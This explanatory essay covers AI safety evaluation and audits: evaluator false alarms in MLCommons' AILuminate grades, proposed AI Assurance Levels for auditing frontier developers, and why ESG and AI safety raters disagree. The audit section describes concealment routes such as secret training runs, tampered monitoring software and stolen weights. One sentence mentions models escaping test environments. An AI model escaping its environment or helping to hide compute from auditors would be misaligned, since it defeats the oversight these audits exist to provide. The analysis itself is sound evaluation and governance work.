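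Now suppose the evaluator catches every violation but also flags 0.2% of safe answers, for both systems:

- Larkfield's measured rate is 0.45% + (0.2% × 99.55%) = 0.649%.
- The reference's measured rate is 1% + (0.2% × 99%) = 1.198%.
- The expected ratio is 0.649 / 1.198, or about 0.54.

The expected grade has fallen from Very Good to Good, although the evaluator treated both systems identically. Adding more prompts would make the wrong grade more likely, because it would reduce the random variation that sometimes gives the model the right grade.

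False alarms move every ratio closer to 1, so they also make bad models look better than they are. A model with a true rate of 1.55% should be graded Fair, but its measured ratio would be about 1.46, which is graded Good. Missed violations distort the ratio less. If the evaluator misses the same share of them in both systems, both counts shrink in proportion and the ratio stays the same.

This matters because MLCommons tuned its evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, which Ghosh and colleagues say gives it a high rate of false alarms. They argue that the same bias affects the reference model's results, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. They are partly right, but the bias cancels completely only for a model whose true violation rate equals the reference's.

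### How often the evaluator is wrong

The invented false-alarm rate of 0.2% is far below those measured in the jailbreak benchmark, though adversarial prompts produce answers that are harder to judge than those in the ordinary safety test. For version 0.5, released in October 2025, MLCommons reported that the evaluator passed 17.1% of violating answers and flagged 29.7% of safe ones. It called these error rates unsuitable for high-stakes decisions and planned to reduce them. A year later, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) reported in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the evaluator passed 16.4% of violating answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The false-alarm rate had apparently risen, although the standard for judging answers had also changed.

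These figures are unsuitable for correcting published scores. An evaluator that flags 37.9% of safe answers and 83.6% of violating ones would flag at least 37.9% of any batch, yet Maple and colleagues report that theirs flagged only 18.65% of answers to the adversarial prompts. The answers they used to check the evaluator must therefore have been unrepresentative, and were probably harder to judge than most. Another weakness is that only one person labelled each of the last 819 answers, although nine people labelled the first 40 and mostly agreed.

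When violations are rare, even a good evaluator can raise more false alarms than it catches real failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a paper on the evaluators that the education company MagicSchool uses, found in practice that a false-positive rate of just 1% can be enough for false alarms to outnumber real failures. For Larkfield's model, 1% would mean about 119 false alarms on top of 54 real violations.

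Maple and colleagues add that relative grading corrects only for error common to all systems, and that the remaining error may vary with an answer's length and format. Suppose Larkfield's model writes long, discursive refusals, and the evaluator flags 0.3% of its safe answers but only 0.1% of the reference model's. The expected ratio is then 0.68, which is well within the Good range.

Having people reread every flagged answer would improve the grades with little work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, they would reread about 78 answers from Larkfield's model and 144 from the reference. This would remove most of the false alarms. The remaining errors would mostly be missed violations, which largely cancel out in the comparison if the evaluator misses them at similar rates for both models.

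### What the error bar should cover

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two things a test score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions the test could have included.

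If Larkfield's model always fails on the same 54 hidden prompts and the evaluator makes no mistakes, repeating the test would give 54 failures every time, so the model's performance on that set of prompts is certain. But a new set might produce 65 failures, and the 22% risk of misgrading comes from this variation between sets.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three established benchmarks. The intervals for generalised accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they include uncertainty from the choice of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In such a pair, one model did better on the benchmark, but a buyer would have little reason to expect it to do better on other questions.

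Evaluators can narrow the wider interval by asking each question several times. They can also use a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. The mixed model gives more precise results but requires more assumptions about the data.

A buyer who reads "Very Good" wants to know how the chatbot will handle requests it hasn't seen, so the error bar on a tier should cover performance on such requests. It should allow for the choice of prompts, random variation in the answers and the evaluator's mistakes, for both the model and the reference, since the grade depends on a ratio. For Larkfield's model, random variation in the two counts alone gives a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.62, which overlaps both the Very Good and Good tiers.

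Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if all 12,000 prompts were independent. MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of others, and twenty variants of one request provide less information than twenty unrelated requests. Evaluator error widens the interval further. Ghosh and colleagues estimate an error band from the evaluator's mistakes and acknowledge that it can span more than one grade.

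Error bars do not cover questions unlike those in the test. Contractors wrote AILuminate's prompts, and its developers recorded in a checklist of ways a benchmark can mislead that they had not taken any prompts from real chatbot use. The checklist was an early version of the method that *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) uses to score benchmarks on such risks.

### Tiers or rates

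MLCommons designed its overall grade for people without technical training who face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a system. The grade is easy to repeat to others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported in one sentence that several frontier models had received "Very Good" or "Good" ratings under standard use. But someone who sees only those words won't know that the models were compared with two small open models.

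Rates can also mislead, because readers could take a published figure of 0.649% for Larkfield's model as the share of its conversations that go wrong. The rate in ordinary use would presumably be much lower, since nearly a third of that figure would be false alarms and every prompt in the test imitates a malicious or vulnerable user. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their absolute rates as precise, but consider their evaluator stable enough for relative grading.

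This is a reasonable argument against publishing a rate on its own, but it does little to justify publishing only the tier. MLCommons calculates the tier from the same rates, so the tier hides the evaluator's errors without removing them. The tier also discards useful information, since models with ratios of 0.51 and 1.49 both get a Good even though one has almost three times as many violations as the other.

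MLCommons could keep the tiers and publish a range when the interval crosses a cut-off. Larkfield's model would then be "Good to Very Good". Below the grade, MLCommons could list the measured rate, its interval, the reference's rate and the version of the test for specialists. A non-expert can read a range of two grades about as easily as a single one, and is less likely to pay extra for a difference that another set of prompts might reverse. The drawback is that many models would get a range. With a reference rate of 1% and 12,000 prompts, a model would need a ratio of about 0.35 or lower to get a clear Very Good, even with a perfect evaluator.

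## Levels that grade the audit instead of the company

MLCommons could put an uncertainty interval around AILuminate's results because each result is based on 12,000 answers. An auditor who spends a month reading a company's records and interviewing its staff has no comparable statistic. Readers still need to know how far to trust the findings, which depends on how long the audit lasted and how much access the auditor had.

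In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and more than 30 co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how thorough an audit was rather than how safe the company is.

The proposal appeared with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that Brundage co-founded to promote outside audits of leading AI developers. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. AVERI doesn't plan to become an audit firm. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes a few pilot audits to show that the idea can work, along with research on audit tools and standards. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that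 would benefit from more auditing, though no donor provides most of the money.

### What each level requires

| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | One system and the decisions about it | Most of what the company says |
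| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, unredacted safety arguments, staff in several departments | One or more systems and wider company practices | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Model weights, training data, internal safety communications, and any process or decision | The whole company | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
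| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The whole company, including its computing hardware | That no one has found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography or a completely new way to cheat |

Suppose Larkfield has four faults:

- Its chatbot writes working attack code in standard tests. An AAL-1 auditor should find this.
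- Managers twice skipped the company's written release check. An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the company's account of its releases. An AAL-2 auditor compares the policy with release checklists and interviews staff, and should notice if the sample includes those two releases.
- Larkfield secretly trained a large second model for internal use. An AAL-2 auditor could miss it completely, but an AAL-3 auditor tracks the company's use of computing power and should see a run of that size.
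- Someone altered the monitoring software to hide a small training run. AAL-3 assumes that the monitoring works. At AAL-4, separate teams check the hardware and the monitoring itself, and whistleblowers can earn a reward for reporting unaccounted computing power.

The audit's scope widens at higher levels to avoid what the co-authors call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company as a whole. The flagship model may be well controlled while a riskier one runs internally. A company may loosen a filter after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Strong safeguards on a public service also help little if thieves can copy the model's weights and run the model without them.

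This reasoning seems sound, but it makes the levels harder to compare. The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that the auditor found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The sample for AAL-3 is that the company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. These conclusions answer different questions, so the second is not a more certain version of the first.

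Some engagements also won't fit neatly into any level. METR's team at Anthropic has access close to an employee's, which goes well beyond AAL-1, but it can't see the model's architecture, which AAL-3 would require. Auditors could report access, duration and scope separately alongside the level to show where an engagement was strong or weak.

### The recommended levels and present practice

The co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They focus on models whose weights are not public. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, perhaps those that have come within three months of the best system during the past year. They leave the choice between the higher levels open.

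The baseline, AAL-1, is modest enough that the co-authors acknowledge some other fields wouldn't count it as an audit. They cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first examples. Neither recommended level is designed to catch a company that lies, so the near-term recommendations would give little help to a regulator worried mainly about deliberate concealment, even if every developer followed them.

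At the end of 2025, most audits fell short even of AAL-2. Most outside evaluators could only send queries to a model and read its answers, and they rarely had more than a few weeks before its release. Some faced tight limits on the number of queries, or had the developer update the model halfway through the evaluation. Companies often changed their systems afterwards without letting evaluators test them again.

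The co-authors knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture and no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. Contracts were usually confidential and negotiated case by case, and the few specialised evaluators depended on developers' goodwill.

The embedded programmes that began in autumn 2026 narrow the gap in access but do less about scope. AAL-2 includes checking whether a company followed its own release procedures. If thezvi is right that none of OpenAI's four assessors is checking its safety commitments, OpenAI's programme as a whole doesn't reach AAL-2, however good the individual projects are.

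### A high level with a bad finding

Larkfield could receive any of these four reports:

| | Good finding | Bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | In three weeks of tests, the auditor couldn't get the chatbot to help with a novel cyberattack. | In three weeks of tests, the chatbot wrote working attack code. |
| **AAL-3** | After two years with full access, the auditor found that managers had followed the release rule every time. | After two years with full access, the auditor found that managers had broken the release rule four times. |

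An audit's level matters most when its finding is favorable. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a certain serious fault. An AAL-1 audit finds it 30% of the time, an AAL-3 audit finds it 90%, and neither ever reports a fault that isn't there. If all 100 have an AAL-1 audit, 94 get a clean report, and 14 of those (about 15%) have the fault. With AAL-3 audits, 82 get a clean report, and only two of those (about 2%) have the fault.

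A clean AAL-1 report therefore reduces the chance of a fault only from 20% to 15%. At either level, a bad finding means the fault exists, so a buyer shouldn't dismiss it because the audit was short. These detection rates are invented, and real auditors will sometimes raise false alarms, but as long as false alarms were rare, a bad finding from a short audit would still be stronger evidence than a clean report.

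A press release headed "Larkfield completes AAL-3 audit" would be true of both reports in the bottom row, but many readers would take it as good news. The abbreviation makes this misreading more likely, because AAL already stands for Authenticator Assurance Level, a US government scale on which a higher number means a more secure login. The co-authors say the overlap is unintentional.

Published reports could reinforce the mistake of reading a high level as a good result for the company. The co-authors expect companies to fix many problems before the results come out, so the public would mostly see good findings and might never learn that a high level can accompany a bad one. A high level could even be a warning sign, since the co-authors suggest more intensive audits where people are more worried about a risk or where a company has strong incentives to cut corners.

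Under the proposal, each audit report would state its scope, exclusions, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. Outsiders would get a standard summary, and the auditor would confirm that any summary the company published was fair. This would help, but a company could still advertise the level alone unless its contract with the auditor forbade it. Stating the finding before the level would also make the finding harder to overlook, as in this example: "Managers broke the release rule in four of eleven releases, according to an AAL-3 audit of the whole company covering the period to 30 June."

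Under the proposal, a certification would also downgrade automatically when the company makes an important change. Larkfield could then drop from AAL-3 to AAL-1 after releasing a safer model, only because nobody had examined the new model yet. Marking the old result "under review" would be less misleading than lowering the level.

### Two levels in accounting

Accountants already separate the strength of an assurance from the result. For limited assurance, they mainly question managers and look for figures that don't make sense, then report that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts were materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, they test the underlying records and state a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. This provides a high level of confidence, but not a guarantee.

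In the sample conclusions, an AAL-1 auditor "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability, while an AAL-2 auditor has reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rule. The paper equates reasonable assurance with AAL-2 and treats the two higher levels as exceeding it.

The wording is worth copying because a negative conclusion shows readers how little the auditor is claiming. It won't prevent every misunderstanding, though. The public still believes that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, a problem accountants call the expectations gap.

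But the comparison with AAL-2 is weaker than it looks, because accountants have detailed rules for what correct accounts contain. The co-authors acknowledge that frontier AI has no accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria, and *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, presents the lack of auditing standards as the problem AVERI wants to solve. Brundage calls AEF-1, the first standard from a forum of AI evaluators, an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard". Until a gold standard exists, two equally thorough AAL-2 auditors could reach opposite conclusions about Larkfield because they disagree about what it should be doing.

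### The Common Criteria and the problem of paperwork

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, have seven Evaluation Assurance Levels that measure the depth of the evaluation. They range from EAL1, which involves basic testing of the product's functions, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. A separate document, the security target, lists what the product is supposed to do and which threats it should withstand.

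Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002. Its security requirements assumed well-managed systems and users who weren't hostile, assumptions that didn't hold on the internet. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro objected that Microsoft had spent a fortune on documents showing that Windows met inadequate requirements. Readers could be fairly confident that Windows met those requirements, but most of them needed a system that met stricter ones.

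Other critics complained that evaluators spent too much time on documents and too little on attacking the product. A maker could reach a higher level by supplying more evidence about the product's design and development, without making it much harder to break into. Evaluations were also slow, so a certificate might cover a version that customers had already replaced. The American scheme later moved away from the levels towards fixed requirements and specific tests for each type of product.

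The clearest lesson for AI is that any report that names the level should also name the requirements. An AAL-3 audit against a weak safety framework would repeat the Windows problem at greater expense. The AAL proposal partly avoids this by having auditors use outside standards and good industry practice as well as the company's own promises, but those standards still have to be written.

The co-authors have learned more from the complaint about outdated certificates, since they want continuous monitoring and conclusions that expire. Their response to the complaint about paperwork is mixed. AAL-2 auditors would repeat some of the company's tests and attack the model themselves, but they would also read many checklists, safety arguments and decision records, all of which a company can polish. The co-authors recognise the danger of box-ticking and want an oversight body to inspect the auditors,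 perhaps by having a second auditor repeat the work.

The deeper weakness is that the AALs, like the EALs, define what goes into an assessment, and nobody has shown how often an audit at each level finds the problems it should. A company could test this by letting a few trusted employees plant harmless faults, such as a falsified release checklist, and counting how many the auditors find. If AAL-2 auditors found no more than AAL-1 auditors, the extra level would not be worth paying for.

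### Cost, secrecy and missing evidence

Cost is a serious objection for smaller developers. The co-authors estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A start-up with an annual budget of $5 million would spend 6% to 12% of it on one AAL-1 audit. The co-authors accept that some small companies might decide not to launch a product.

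They reply that companies should buy only as much assurance as the risk justifies, and that automation and shared tools should lower the price. One such tool is BenchRisk, the AVERI-backed method for scoring benchmarks used on AILuminate. Brundage suggests that auditors could apply it to a company's confidential tests and vouch for their quality without publishing them. The savings may not last, because the co-authors also expect auditors to need more computing power as the stakes rise. For the largest developers, the demands on senior engineers' time may matter more than the fee.

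Deep access also creates risks. An auditor who can reach model weights or unpublished research becomes another target for thieves, and one working for several developers might carry secrets between them. The co-authors propose company-issued laptops, work on company premises, background checks and dividing sensitive material among different auditors. They also point to secure computing environments that let an auditor test a model while keeping the model and the test questions private. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

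These measures keep information from leaking during an audit, but they don't settle what the public may read afterwards. The co-authors want arbitration when the two sides disagree about redactions. Even with fair redactions, readers may lose most of the evidence the auditor found most useful, as METR's October report on Anthropic showed. They would then have to rely heavily on the stated level and the auditor's reputation.

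The co-authors concede the main technical objection, which is that AAL-3 currently looks very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that with prompt investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they called both dates uncertain. They propose pilots, research into tamper-evident records of training, and rewards for whistleblowers. They also accept that no verification system can give an absolute guarantee.

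The hardest part is proving that the company has left nothing out. Suppose Larkfield owns 10,000 AI chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and auditors can account for 7 million. If training a new frontier model takes 5 million chip-hours, the missing 200,000 are far too few to train one secretly. But if removing an existing model's safeguards takes 2,000, the missing hours are enough to do that a hundred times. Better accounting would shrink the gap but would not reveal that an employee had stolen the model's weights on a USB stick.

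## Why raters disagree about the same company

Two auditors with the same access can disagree about what a company should be doing, and raters who work from public documents have even more room to disagree. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, gave Meta's safety framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. They point out that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but Meta only 5%.

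Investors have had this problem for longer with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Two ESG ratings of the same company often conflict. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, traced the conflicts to three sources, which also apply to AI ratings.

### Three sources of disagreement

- Scope divergence arises when raters count different things. One rater may include lobbying while another leaves it out.
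- Measurement divergence arises when raters count the same thing but measure it differently. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover, another by the number of court cases.
- Weight divergence arises when raters disagree about how much each item matters.

Suppose two raters score Larkfield out of 100:

| Item | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
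| Testing | 80 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Governance | 40 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Safety research | 90 | 0.2 | Not covered | None |
| Military contracts | Not covered | None | 20 | 0.2 |
| Total | 70 | | 40 | |

The 30-point gap splits into three parts:

1. For scope, take only the items that one rater covers and the other doesn't. Safety research adds 18 points to A's total and military contracts add 4 to B's, so scope accounts for 14 points.
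2. For measurement, apply the same weights to the items both raters cover. With the averages of their weights, 0.45 for testing and 0.35 for governance, the disagreement about testing is worth 30 × 0.45 = 13.5 points. Governance adds nothing because the scores match.
3. The remaining 2.5 points come from the different weights.

If A and B agreed on weights, they would still be 27.5 points apart.

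### Six sustainability raters and 924 companies

Berg and colleagues did this with real ratings from KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. They also got the 709 indicators behind the ratings. Their main comparison covers the 924 companies that all six rated in 2014.

Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, on a scale where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures reliability across the whole group, was 0.55, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want for even tentative conclusions. A company in Sustainalytics' top 10% could be below average according to another rater.

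The raters organise their indicators in incompatible ways, so the researchers first sorted all 709 into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety. They averaged each rater's indicators within a category, then used regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced that rater's published ratings. These weighted averages explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers could then split the gap between any two raters' ratings as in the Larkfield example, except that they estimated the common weights statistically.

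Across the 15 pairs of raters, measurement contributed 56% of the divergence on average, scope 38% and weight only 6%. These shares varied a lot between pairs. KLD and MSCI belonged to the same company and probably used similar data, so 81% of their divergence came from scope. For Moody's and Refinitiv, 79% came from measurement.

Some measurement disagreements are about plain facts. It is easy to look up whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people, yet the raters' scores for this had a correlation of just 0.59. Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores for lobbying were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other. Governance as a whole had the lowest average correlation of the three ESG dimensions, at 0.30, compared with 0.53 for the environment. That is a bad sign for AI raters, who spend much of their effort on governance.

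Differences in weights explain a surprisingly small share of the disagreement, given how much the raters' priorities differed. KLD gave most weight to climate risk, product safety and pay, while Moody's gave most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. A likely explanation is that companies that do well with a rater in one category tend to do well with that rater in others, so moving weight between categories changes little.

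The split between measurement and scope is less certain than the finding about weights. It depends on how broad the categories are. With 26 broader categories, measurement's share rose to 60%, but if the researchers had matched only identical indicators, all the divergence would have counted as scope. Another statistical method made scope as important as measurement, and weights again played a minor part.

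### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues also found that a rater's general opinion of a company seems to affect its scores on particular topics. They call this the rater effect, though psychologists know it as the halo effect.

The researchers tested for this by asking how well simple facts predict a category score. The company alone explained 22% of the variation, while the combination of company and rater explained 38%. Some companies really are better at some things than others, so the researchers repeated the test after allowing for each company's average score in each category. Adding the combination of company and rater then raised the figure from 47% to 62%, a similar increase.

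One possible cause is that agencies assign analysts to companies instead of topics, so an analyst who admires a company may read all its evidence generously. Another is that some raters, S&P Global told the researchers, won't give a good score on an indicator if the company leaves the matching question blank, whatever it does in practice. A company that ignores the questionnaire would then do badly in many categories. The study doesn't establish which cause matters most.

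A reviewer's general opinion of an AI company could affect the scores they give it on separate topics. Anthropic leads five of the AI Safety Index's six domains, which could mean that it is better in all five or that some reviewers think well of it in general. At SaferAI, one researcher gave the initial scores for three of the assessment's four parts. Rating organisations could reduce the risk by having each reviewer score one topic for every company. Hiding the companies' names would help more, but anyone qualified to grade a safety framework would probably recognise whose it was.

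### Why credit raters agree

To illustrate how closely credit ratings agree, Berg and colleagues calculated a 99% correlation between them, using data from a 1998 study. They replaced the letter grades with whole numbers, which assumes equal steps between grades. The correlation also wouldn't show whether one rater always graded one step higher than the other. Still, neither problem could explain a gap as large as the one between 99% and 54%.

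There are two proposed reasons why ESG raters disagree about the same company more than credit raters do. First, credit raters all try to predict the probability that a borrower will default, while ESG raters have to decide what good conduct means. Second, credit raters work from company accounts, which have become more uniform over a century, while much ESG disclosure is voluntary and follows competing standards.

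Defaults also show whether ratings were too generous. Suppose two agencies each give a B to 1,000 borrowers, and both say a B means a 2% chance of default within a year. If 21 of the first agency's borrowers default and 60 of the second's do, investors can see that the second agency's Bs are too generous. The second agency then has a commercial reason to tighten its standards, which brings its grades closer to the first agency's.

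Checking ratings against defaults is slow for the best grades. If top-rated borrowers each have a one in 1,000 chance of defaulting each year, an agency that rates 200 of them should expect about one default every five years. Several defaults close together could be chance, and an agency that rates too generously could go uncorrected for a long time.

AI raters are in a much worse position than credit raters because they have no agreed equivalent of a default, they rate perhaps a dozen companies, and the disasters that worry them most have not happened. They could count smaller incidents, such as models escaping from test environments, but companies often decide whether to disclose them. A developer that looks hard for such incidents and reports them would also have a worse record than one that doesn't. If AI raters' scores reached a correlation of 99%, it would be hard to tell whether the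 ratings were accurate or the raters had adopted the same opinions.

### SaferAI's scores for 12 frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted dimensions:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could cause harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurable thresholds it sets.
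- Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who checks and what the company discloses.

Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the practice, and 50% means it covers the practice moderately well but with important gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". After the first scoring, two more researchers checked the results for consistency, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but readers could judge their reliability better if they knew how often the researchers agreed before discussing them.

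Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored 10% or less on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and seven of the 12 got zero for internal audit.

The scores are low partly because SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. SaferAI calls the result an aspirational benchmark. A company that adopted the best provision in any of the 12 frameworks for every criterion would still score only 54%. (The paper's summary gives 51%, apparently because it uses a lower figure for risk analysis.) A score of 34% is nearly two-thirds of what a company could get by copying its competitors, but a reader of Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely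 lacking* (2025), a news report on an earlier release of the ratings, could easily take it for a failing grade.

SaferAI read only the frameworks. In its first ratings, in 2024, it had also counted research papers and the documents that companies publish with their models, but it decided that this favoured companies that publish a lot. It also reasoned that a paper might describe something a company tried once and then dropped. In 2022, for example, Anthropic had described open-ended searches for model faults, and SaferAI couldn't tell whether the company still did them.

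This makes the comparison fairer but less informative about what companies do. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. A company could also score well with a danger threshold set far too high, because the criteria mostly check whether a process exists, not whether it's any good. The team acknowledges both problems.

According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The scores above are older. Anthropic's score, for instance, is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

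### Meta above Google DeepMind

SaferAI attributes Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind to the rating's focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework has clearer commitments on modelling risks and more detailed ones on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording. Other raters also count things like safety research, which SaferAI leaves out. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the assessments measure different things and don't contradict each other.

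The scores for the four dimensions give a slightly different picture:

| | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 12% |
| Average with equal weights | 21.25% | 20.5% |
| Average with risk treatment counted twice | 21.0% | 21.8% |

The two strengths that SaferAI mentions, risk modelling and monitoring, don't explain much of Meta's lead over Google DeepMind. Risk modelling belongs to risk identification, where Meta leads by only one point, and monitoring belongs to risk treatment, where Google DeepMind is ahead. Most of Meta's advantage comes from risk analysis and evaluation. Google DeepMind's discretionary wording may explain more of the gap, since it could lower the company's score in any dimension.

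Meta's lead also depends on the weights. If risk treatment counts twice, Meta scores (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) / 5 = 21.0 and Google DeepMind scores (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 12) / 5 = 21.8, which reverses the order. The order reverses whenever risk treatment has more than about 1.43 times the weight of each other category. A rater could reasonably choose such a weight, because treatment covers the measures that actually stop a model from causing harm. Another rater could reply that safeguards are no use if the company hasn't decided when to apply them, and so give more weight to risk analysis, which would favour Meta.

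The top place is just as sensitive to the weights. Doubling the weight of either risk identification or risk analysis would put OpenAI above Anthropic. But larger gaps remain under almost any weighting. OpenAI scores higher than Meta in all four dimensions, so no set of weights could put Meta ahead. For Meta to overtake Anthropic, risk analysis would need nearly ten times the weight of each other dimension.

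Changing the weights of SaferAI's dimensions can't explain AI Lab Watch's scores. Even if risk treatment were the only dimension that counted, Google DeepMind would lead Meta by 27 to 20, compared with 20 to 5 in AI Lab Watch's scores. Changing the weights of individual criteria within a dimension could widen the gap, but a ratio of four to one suggests differences in scope or measurement. Scope is the obvious candidate, since SaferAI ignores most of what a company does outside its own framework. Google DeepMind scores 20% on both scales by coincidence, because the percentages measure different things.

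### The same order at different levels

Five companies have both a SaferAI score and a Safety Frameworks grade from the AI Safety Index:

| Company | SaferAI | Index, July 2026 | Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D+ |

SaferAI's order matches the July order except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement. For n companies, where d is the difference between a company's two ranks, it is:

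ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Two of the five companies each differ by one place between the two rankings, so the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. This correlation is high, but with only five companies, two random orders would agree at least this well about 4% of the time.

Companies revised their frameworks between SaferAI's assessment and the July Index, so the two sets of graders were often reading different documents, which weakens the comparison. The Future of Life Institute's December grades are closer in time to SaferAI's assessment, and with those the correlation falls to about 0.58. Some of the fall comes from ties, because three companies got a C+ and two got a D+, and letter grades don't show differences within those groups. But the December panel clearly put Google DeepMind above Meta, and SaferAI didn't.

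The two assessments aren't independent either. The Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for this domain from SaferAI, which also shared its evidence, and left only the scoring to its own reviewers. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked a clause in a framework, the reviewers could easily have missed it too. The agreement suggests that people who read similar evidence rank companies in a similar order, but it doesn't show that a rater who chose its own indicators and gathered its own evidence would do the same.

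Because the four indicators are the same, differences in scope can't explain much of the disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind. The remaining possible explanations are revised frameworks, different judgements of the same text and different weights. For example, an Index reviewer who gave the most weight to risk treatment could have agreed with all of SaferAI's scores and still ranked Google DeepMind first.

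A rank correlation also ignores the level of the grades. Anthropic ranks first with both raters, but one gives it 34% and the other a B-. In an American school, 34% is a failing grade and a B- is fairly good. Both raters would give the same answer to a buyer who wanted the best available framework, but they might give opposite answers to a regulator who wanted to know whether that framework was good enough, because their scales have different anchors and no outcome data exist to show which is better.

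### One method or several

The simplest remedy would be to make every rater use the same method. Berg and colleagues write that when raters disagree, companies get mixed signals about what to improve, and may not bother if a change that raises their score with one rater does nothing for their score with another. They add that if a board ties executives' pay to one rating, the executives may chase that rating and neglect everything else. A common method would also help regulators. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* raises the possibility that they will one day have to judge whether frameworks are adequate, which is hard to do fairly with several incompatible scales.

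*The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) argues that ESG ratings should not be standardised, because standardisation would make an imperfect measure permanent, give companies a fixed target to manipulate and remove the incentive to find a better measure. It also argues that combining several issues into one score requires a value judgement, which nobody can make on everyone's behalf.

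A voting paradox can also arise when people rank AI risks. Suppose one person worries most about cyberattacks, then biological weapons, then loss of control. A second ranks them biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks. A third ranks them loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons. By two votes to one, the group puts cyberattacks above biological weapons, biological weapons above loss of control, and loss of control above cyberattacks, so it has no consistent order. A standards body could still pick a set of weights, but it couldn't claim that they were simply what the public wanted.

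Differences in values justify some of the disagreement between raters, but less than they seem to. Values properly affect what a rater counts and how much weight it gets, and those two choices accounted for 44% of the divergence among ESG raters. The other 56% came from measurement. Values may explain why one rater cares about separating the roles of chair and chief executive, but not why two raters disagree about whether a company has done so.

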